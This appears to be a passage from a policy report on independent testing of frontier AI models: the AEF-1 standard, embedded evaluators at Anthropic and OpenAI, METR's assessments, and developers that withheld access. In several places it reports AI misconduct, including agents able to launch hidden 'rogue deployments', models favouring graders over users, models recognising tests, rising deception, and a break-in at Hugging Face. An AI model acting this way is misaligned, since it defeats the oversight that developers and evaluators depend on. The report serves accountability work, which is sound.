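Evaluators have tried to agree on a shared set of terms to insist on. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, drew up a standard called AEF-1, whose full title refers to "minimum operating conditions" for independent third-party evaluations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and Charles Foster as the standard's first three authors and dates its current version to 4 December 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI published its contract excerpts.

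As Adan and colleagues summarise the standard, an evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to a model, and should ideally have access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard in its own work:

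| Condition | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access | Ask for a version close to the one the public will get and another without safety filters or safety training; report any access that was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclose funding; accept none that depends on results; give developers no control over the work |
| Autonomy | Choose the methods and control the analysis and the text of its public reports |
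| Transparency | Publish the tests run, the results, the model versions used and the period of access |
| Sensitive information | Remove dangerous details and protected intellectual property; state whether the cuts materially affect the conclusions |

SecureBio lets developers read its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, but they may not redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". Where it can, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

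That rule on redactions seems to conflict with the excerpts from OpenAI's contracts, which require written approval for any publication and don't exempt unfavourable findings from review. SecureBio has tested several of OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-5.5, and published an independent report on that one. SecureBio may have negotiated better terms, or OpenAI may have chosen not to use all the power its contracts gave it, in which case SecureBio's independence would depend partly on OpenAI's restraint.

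AEF-1 can help evaluators decide which contracts to refuse and help readers judge finished reports, but it gives nobody a right to test a model. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard assumes evaluators have enough access to do an assessment, and they ask whether evaluators can get that access on their own terms and keep it over time. A well-known organisation can turn down a bad contract and expect a better offer, but a small or new one may have to sign it or wait for the public release.

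## Evaluators working inside the company

An evaluator's contract usually covers one model in the days or weeks before its release. By the time the tests end, the developer's employees may already be using the model widely, as OpenAI's staff were with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The results then come too late to prevent harm from that early use.

METR warned in 2025 about the harm an unreleased model could do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as how much of its AI use it monitors and how staff respond to worrying behaviour. A test of the model alone can't measure these procedures. Apollo also points out that a test of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

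Apollo concludes that outside testing needs embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards this in stages between October 2025 and November 2026, and METR took part in every stage.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic presents evidence about a particular danger and argues for a conclusion about how large the risk is. METR first reviewed one of these reports, a pilot report on sabotage, in October 2025. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the draft and supplied further evidence in writing and in conversation. Much of the report's evidence was beyond what a tester with only API access could collect. It included an audit of the model's alignment, details of safeguards, and trials with "model organisms", which are models researchers deliberately train to have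 a flaw so they can study it.

For the 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR also received a draft of an internal review of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Two months later, it used the same material when it reviewed Anthropic's report on automated research, background knowledge that an evaluator who tests one model and leaves doesn't have.

A reviewer in this position can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, but the company chooses the question and produces most of the evidence. On automated research, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the claim that catastrophic risk was very low if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. It accepted the claim because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. On sabotage, METR was more confident because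 the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

That is sensible reasoning about a model already in use, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to start using the next one.

### Four companies in early 2026

In November 2025 METR described a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

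Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot with METR from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how its pace of progress was changing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose, METR wrote a single public report. It sent them a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole.

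Because the pilot assessed companies, METR did not have to wait for a release. It designed the exercise so that evaluators could repeat it periodically, and models kept internal were as relevant as those a company planned to sell. METR could also consider the agents together with their safeguards.

METR mainly asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would succeed despite the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against attempts to find and stop them. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase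 substantially in the following months.

METR was unusually open about the concessions it made to get four rival companies into one exercise. It objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. As a result, the public learned something about the industry but did not learn which of the four companies was the most careful.

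METR also sent people into companies for narrower jobs. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, an exercise that an Anthropic employee had initiated. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

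In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz.

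Anthropic began with METR, giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The fullest press account of the terms, Сизов's Ukrainian-language *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), reports that the tools are roughly those Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams use, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

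METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

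OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four evaluators and gave each a separate assignment.

Apollo has the broadest assignment. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will check whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

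METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing models' internals, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and that seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less of an independent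 check.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A separate topic for each evaluator |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | Selected models, data and records |
| Veto over reports | None | None for Transluce, but it can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
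| Delay | Unclear | OpenAI can request one |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

OpenAI also restricts what evaluators can publish from what its staff tell them. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a training task accidentally rewarded a model for misleading people, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo also says that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

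The restriction on Transluce is harder to defend. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can publish results only about released models. The public case for embedding evaluators rests on the danger from models that nobody outside the company can see, yet this contract keeps findings about those models from the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one compensating term. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, so at least some people with authority over the company will see them.

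Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for and what it got. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, which supports Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI has not yet met Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

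Anthropic's terms are better as written, since they give METR a broader scope and a stronger right to publish, but they depend heavily on METR. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but friendships can also influence judgement. Gyges points out that financial auditors would normally have to step aside over close personal ties.

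Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of placing examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power. A bank can't tell its examiners to leave, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR can do little more than publish, or leave and explain why. Still, Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss a critical report by people who have seen the inside of the company.

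### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on what this kind of access achieves comes from METR's work at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

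METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

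The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Someone outside Anthropic could attempt part of this analysis with published scores, but explaining the acceleration would be much harder. A company that hires more researchers and buys more chips may improve its models faster without any help from AI, so an evaluator needs to know how much its staff and computing power have grown. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain too. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

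METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of research. The private version put the central estimate of the speed-up at just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

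The public wording made the result sound more reassuring than the private text did, though it wasn't false. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this type of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Without the private report, METR would have had a much weaker basis for questioning Anthropic's account.

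According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

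Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions a more serious problem. Readers could have trusted a competent evaluator to report evidence that clearly supported one conclusion, but when experts could reasonably disagree, other experts need to see the evidence to judge whether they would reach the same conclusion.

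Anthropic has a safety reason for the redactions. Details of how a company has sped up its research could help competitors do the same, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. But those details are also worth a lot of money, so an outsider can't tell how much safety or commercial interest drove each redaction.

In this case, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, a broader right than the one it announced in October, which covered only a few narrow categories. METR had started work two months before the announcement, so the difference may be due to older terms. If the broader right also applies to future reports, the promise of narrow redactions will have little effect.

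On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

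Several weeks before the report came out, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argued against relying on evaluators' private judgement. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants have agreed on what the numbers mean and how to check them. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, including whether a model might try to undermine its developers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that a wider group of researchers can work out what standards evaluators should apply.

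Her argument fits the November assessment well. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading without exposing Anthropic's secrets to competitors. That would be an improvement, but researchers outside this small group still couldn't test the method or suggest a better one.

### Apollo's proposal to assess training runs

An evaluator inside the company can still find problems too late if it studies only models that have finished training. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a proposal for third-party "Training-Run Assessments", in which outsiders examine the training process. The proposal covers checkpoints, the environments in which a model practises tasks, and the signals used to reward it.

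In earlier work, Apollo and OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader (the system that scores a model's attempts) rewards over what users ask for. An evaluator with only the finished model might notice this preference but would struggle to tell when it appeared or what caused it. With a series of checkpoints, the evaluator could find when the behaviour began to grow, then look at which tasks the developer was rewarding at the time. If the evaluator did this during training, the developer could correct the rewards before continuing.

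Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the developer should make a specific claim about safety, and that evaluators should look for evidence that would verify or falsify it and report the result publicly. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo follows this design. The first claim being evaluated is that training did not give models an incentive for subversion. OpenAI will provide selected checkpoints, relevant training data and results, and records of changes it made during training. Because OpenAI selects the material, Apollo will need to explain whether it saw enough to reach a conclusion about the whole training run.

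METR has proposed that embedded evaluators also ask whether training may suppress the evidence of worse misalignment. A developer that penalises every lie it detects may end up with an honest model, or with one that tells only the lies the developer can't detect. The two could look the same in a final test. Records of what the developer detected and penalised during training would give an evaluator a better chance of telling them apart, though Cotra's point about the lack of settled methods applies here too.

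### Whether other developers have followed

It is unclear whether Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI has let outside evaluators work inside the company on similar terms. Google and Meta partly did so in the pilot of early 2026, when they gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. Microsoft and xAI did not take part, and METR does not list them as past partners for pilot risk assessments, though it does list Amazon.

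Google and Meta have also agreed to hire external auditors under the accord that AI companies signed with the White House, but the accord doesn't necessarily require access as deep as Amodei proposed. OpenAI presented its November arrangement as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. If so, a company can meet those commitments without giving any outsider the access an employee has.

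## Developers that gave no access, or gave it late

As of June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had not publicly mentioned any outside test of their leading models before release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such companies differ in important ways from those that shared a model late or were still negotiating, though people often call all of them holdouts.

There are few clear cases on record of a developer refusing an evaluator's or government's request for a model. Meta came close to refusing in 2024, when it argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in 2026, possibly because the White House wanted it to. xAI told the Institute that it had commissioned no independent tests of Grok 3, but that doesn't show that anyone had asked for the model.

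More often, a developer releases a model without mentioning outside testing, so readers can't tell whether no outsider tested it or the developer kept the tests private. Other developers give evaluators access only after release, or report outside tests without naming the testers. Unnamed testers are better than none, but readers can't ask them what they found or check whether they were independent.

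| Developer and model | What the developer has disclosed about outside tests before release |
|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 | No mention |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight named organisations, none of them a government body |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Private testers, named five months after release; UK AISI got the model only after release |
| xAI, Grok 3 | None commissioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Testers not named |
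| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No mention in the model card |
| DeepSeek, R1 and V4 | No mention |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.5 Max | No mention |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No mention |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state academy |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None commissioned |

"No mention" means that the Future of Life Institute found none when it graded the company.

### Meta

Meta said nothing about outside tests of Llama 4, its leading model in 2025, but it gave the Institute a list of eight organisations that tested Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. Among them, Scale AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests, HandshakeAI tested how well it withstood jailbreaks, Irregular covered hacking, and Apollo Research looked at deception and loss of control.

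The other four (Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design) worked on biosecurity. Meta described their work as "engagements" that included threat modelling, designing experiments and interpreting results, which sounds closer to advising on Meta's own tests than to running independent ones. Organisations listed in response to the survey were also supposed to have no financial ties to the developer. Scale AI doesn't meet that condition, because Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

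At least some of this testing came before the launch. Apollo's entry for Muse Spark is dated 26 May, but Meta had already reported Apollo's main finding, from a near-final checkpoint, when it announced the model. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, an outside red team also found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI product before launch.

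However, Meta had already given early checkpoints of the model to a small percentage of its users, after preliminary safety assessments and with protections against chemical and biological misuse switched on. It is unclear whether any outside evaluator had tested those checkpoints by then.

After Apollo found that Muse Spark often recognised tests, Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. In 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, the model's output included a suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal benchmarks. This suggests that private tests are harder for a model to recognise.

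Neither the British nor the American institute has publicly confirmed testing a Meta model before release. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Given that policy, the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no test took place.

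Meta seems to be late in signing an agreement with the US government rather than unwilling to sign one. In late June 2026, it was still saying that it hoped to sign soon.

The case for a government test became stronger two weeks later. Meta wrote in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) that it could no longer rule out that the model, without safeguards, met its "high risk" threshold for hacking. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the model's success rate had risen from 65.4% in April to 92.9%. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable after adding safeguards, and it opened the model to outside software developers. It is unclear whether CAISI saw Muse Spark 1.1 before its release.

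In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). It kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

Meta's April safety assessment doesn't fully cover Muse Spark Open, because it left out malicious fine-tuning on the assumption that users would not have the weights. Anyone can fine-tune the open model. Meta had promised a further report if it released a version with substantially different risks. The most important test for outsiders to run before the release would have been trying to fine-tune the open model, but it is unclear whether any did.

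### Google DeepMind and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for major models that went beyond the existing frontier.

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model fully launched. Experimental releases, she explained, were meant to give people limited access to a model so that Google could improve it from their feedback. But days earlier, Google had opened this model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

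Twenty-two days after the release, Google published an eight-page model card with a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document that described specific tests and reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers in the document but did not name them or say whether UK AISI was among them.

On 29 August, the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. They argued that calling a public model "experimental" did not free Google from its obligations, and asked for a definite timetable for future safety reports. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) and TIME both covered the letter.

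Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It told TIME that the private testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also acknowledged that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release. The first part of the reply was accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean that the institute had checked the model before its release.

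Google probably didn't break the Seoul commitments by giving UK AISI the model late, because they don't require a government test before release. But signatories also agreed to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks, "if at all", and the parliamentarians were right that Google hadn't done this. In April, one sentence stating that UK AISI had not had early access would have been enough. Google had also failed to answer an earlier press question on the subject.

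The timing of the private tests is less clear than Google's reply suggests. Google told the Future of Life Institute that its testers had access to "Preview 05-06", a label that suggests a version from 6 May, six weeks after the model's public release on 25 March. Google may have counted those tests as pre-deployment because it still regarded the earlier versions as experimental. Google mentioned an outside test on 28 April, so at least one must have happened by then, but whether any took place before 25 March is uncertain.

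OpenAI also published late. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published a safety report 22 days later. PauseAI's British director said the group had focused on Google partly because DeepMind is based in London.

The British government was more restrained than the parliamentarians. When asked about Google's compliance in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was in discussions with all the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Google seems to have changed its practice afterwards. The question that Narayan declined to answer in January 2026 was based on the premise that Google had given UK AISI access to Gemini 3 before deployment.

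### xAI

xAI took part at Bletchley and signed the Seoul commitments, but its account of outside testing has changed with almost every model. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned none for Grok 3, then reported long and deep access to Grok 4 for testers it didn't name.

METR evaluated Grok 4 at some point in 2025 and may have been one of them. xAI published no details of the tests at the time. TIME noted that in late August 2025, weeks after the launch, xAI still hadn't released any safety report for Grok 4.

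In the model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, xAI reported only its own tests. These showed an increase in both deception and manipulation, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI mentioned no outside tester who could have checked how serious the increase was. The company later did not answer the Institute's 2026 survey, and its overall grade fell from D to F. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

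xAI's agreement with CAISI in May 2026 could have marked a change, but neither side has publicly identified a model that CAISI tested or reported what it found. That isn't necessarily xAI's doing, given the reported pause on CAISI's public reports. But it leaves xAI with a signed agreement and no test that an outsider can read about.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, the leading French developer, took part in the Bletchley summit and signed the commitments made at Seoul. It came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grading. The reviewers urged it to publish a full safety framework, which it had promised at Seoul to publish by early 2025. They also complained that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. If that is fair, Mistral may have said nothing about outside testing because its leaders see little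 danger to test for.

DeepSeek and Alibaba also have not answered the Institute's surveys or published a safety framework. Unlike Mistral, they were not among the original Seoul signatories, so they had not promised a framework there.

Among Chinese developers, Z.ai has the most evidence to examine. It signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu. The only tester it has named is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, which it named in late 2025. When asked in 2026, Z.ai said it had commissioned no independent tests before release. It also said it had not yet published an official safety framework, two years after promising one.

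The 2026 answer probably concerns GLM-5, the model the Institute was grading, though the survey form still listed the older GLM-4.6. If Z.ai was answering about GLM-4.6, it contradicted what it had said about CAICT. Alternatively, Z.ai may not have counted a state academy as "independent", or a test by one as "commissioned".

CAICT's work can have value even though it is under a ministry, since CAISI and UK AISI are also parts of government. But Z.ai disclosed too little about the test. It described the subject only as "general safety issues". When the Institute asked about timing, Z.ai chose the answer that all outside tests for scheming, hacking and awareness of being tested had come before broad internal use. That answer would be true even if CAICT had never tested for any of those things.

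The Institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai and Alibaba for "complete passivity" in leaving safety to government guidance, and wanted them to do more research of their own. A developer that relies on its regulator may see no need for a private evaluator, particularly a foreign one.

The Institute doesn't grade Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. It is unclear whether Moonshot or Nvidia has let any outsider test its models before release. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI, and METR lists Amazon as a past partner for pilot risk assessments, but neither fact shows that an outsider tested a particular model before release.

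### Testing a model after its weights are public

Evaluators don't need a developer's cooperation to test a model whose weights have been published. They can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, so the developer can't close their account or cap their queries. The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train on them. Unless the licence forbids it, evaluators can also fine-tune the model and study its activations. They can publish what they find because they haven't signed a secrecy agreement.

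METR tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement, and the American, British and Singaporean institutes practised joint testing on Llama 3.1. Developers also test competitors' open models. Meta did so when it measured how well Muse Spark could manipulate people in simulated social engineering attacks, because the closed models it wanted for comparison refused too often to give usable scores. Muse Spark scored 57.3, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 54.0, Alibaba's Qwen3 47.2 and DeepSeek V3 41.2.

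The main practical obstacle is hardware. Stored in a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Muse Spark Open take up about 1.6 terabytes. An evaluator would need at least 21 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load them, and more to run long tests or fine-tune the model. A government institute can afford that many chips, but many university groups can't.

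Testing afterwards also comes too late to change the release, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers get the model on the same day as the evaluators, so nobody has time to prepare defences.

A developer that publishes its model's weights may still keep private other things an evaluator might want, such as the training data, earlier checkpoints and its own test results. Evaluators also can't tell from the weights how well the developer's hosted product is protected, because its filters and monitoring are separate programs.

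Tests after release can still help businesses decide whether to use a model and show governments which abilities have become available to everyone. They may also influence the developer's next release. But open models need testing before release more than closed ones do, because mistakes can't be undone after release, and they seem to be getting less of it. White House officials reportedly plan to review only closed models. Under that plan, the government could review Muse Wonder before its release but would not review Muse Spark Open.

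### The reasons for staying out

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have not reported any outside testing, and it is unclear why. Most of the known arguments for withholding or delaying access therefore come from companies that later gave at least some.

Financial cost is a weak reason for withholding or delaying access, because METR accepts no payment from AI companies and taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI. Staff time and delays to launches are stronger reasons. Engineers have to set up a secure connection and answer the evaluators' questions in the busiest weeks before a launch, and companies worried as early as 2024 that tests would hold up their releases. These demands are probably harder for a small developer to meet than for Meta or Google.

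Secrecy is a weaker reason to refuse pre-release testing of an open model than of a closed one, because the developer plans to publish the weights anyway. The developer might still worry that the launch date or an unfinished version will leak, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement should cover that.

Open release lets anyone inspect a model for faults, and an open model may well receive more scrutiny in the end than a closed one. A developer might also argue that this makes early access unnecessary, but scrutiny after release comes too late for faults that needed to be found before the weights went out.

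The most plausible reason for giving no access, or giving it late, is that stronger models are already available. A weaker model may then add little danger, and evaluators have limited time. Official texts partly reflect this reasoning. The White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the European Union's code of practice waives outside evaluation for a model already shown to be comparably safe.

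A model can trail the leaders in general ability and still be dangerous in one field. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on practical steps towards chemical and biological attacks. The best open model scored 56.3 on biological threats, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and 53.3 on chemical threats, against 66.7. Both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation.

Meta had classed Muse Spark as "high risk" in this area before it added safeguards. It based that judgement on a wider set of tests, so the comparison doesn't prove that the open model belongs in the same class. But the comparison does make "we are behind the frontier" a poor reason for a developer to skip an outside test, especially when users can remove the model's safeguards.

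## What brought developers in: rivals, governments and law

The developers that gave evaluators access had the same worries about secrecy and delay as those that didn't. They may have gone ahead because a few leading companies set a norm that their rivals then matched, because governments pushed them to, or because laws were starting to require it.

These explanations predict different patterns of dates. If companies were imitating a leader, they should have joined soon after its public step, without being asked. If governments brought them in, they should have joined in groups, around summits and official requests. If the law brought them in, they should have joined close to when legal duties began.

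### Who went first and who followed

| Kind of access | First developers | Later developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test by UK AISI | Google DeepMind, reportedly by February 2024 | Anthropic, June 2024; OpenAI, December 2024 |
| Agreement with CAISI | Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 |
| Pre-release test by Apollo | OpenAI, September 2024 | Anthropic, May 2025; Meta, by April 2026 |
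| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |

Most of these gaps are too long for imitation to explain well. Anthropic and OpenAI signed publicly with the American institute on the same day. Three more companies signed 20 months later, also on a single day. A company that wanted to match its rivals is unlikely to have waited that long and then signed on the same day as two others.

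Google's early cooperation with Britain didn't start a trend. Anthropic released Claude 3 without testing by UK AISI, and gave the institute access to its next major model only after Politico reported this. Bad publicity explains the change at least as well as Google's example does.

The spread of private testing fits imitation of rivals a little better, though it was slow. Anthropic and Meta both worked with Apollo after OpenAI did, and no government is known to have asked them to. But they may simply have wanted Apollo's expertise in deception by models, a problem Anthropic's own staff were seeing by 2025.

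The strongest evidence that developers copied their rivals is the placing of evaluators inside companies. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made their pledges in the same month, and their companies announced their arrangements about a month apart. But OpenAI also had other reasons. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, an incident that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, says set off the latest push for safety. The White House accord also came after Altman's pledge but before OpenAI's contracts, which OpenAI presented as a way of meeting the accord.

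A leader can also influence its rivals by proposing something they would do together. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to a CNN report relayed by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers police themselves. So far the proposal has led to talks but has not given testers access to models.

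The companies' stated reasons don't establish why they agreed to testing, because few companies would want to say that they were copying a competitor or giving in to pressure. Microsoft spoke of advancing the science of testing, and Google spoke of keeping its commitments.

### Official requests

Government pressure fits the dates better, because companies made their 2023 and 2024 promises in groups, at government summits and announcements. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though, since companies at a summit sign on the same day whatever their motives. Many signatories also never reported an outside test.

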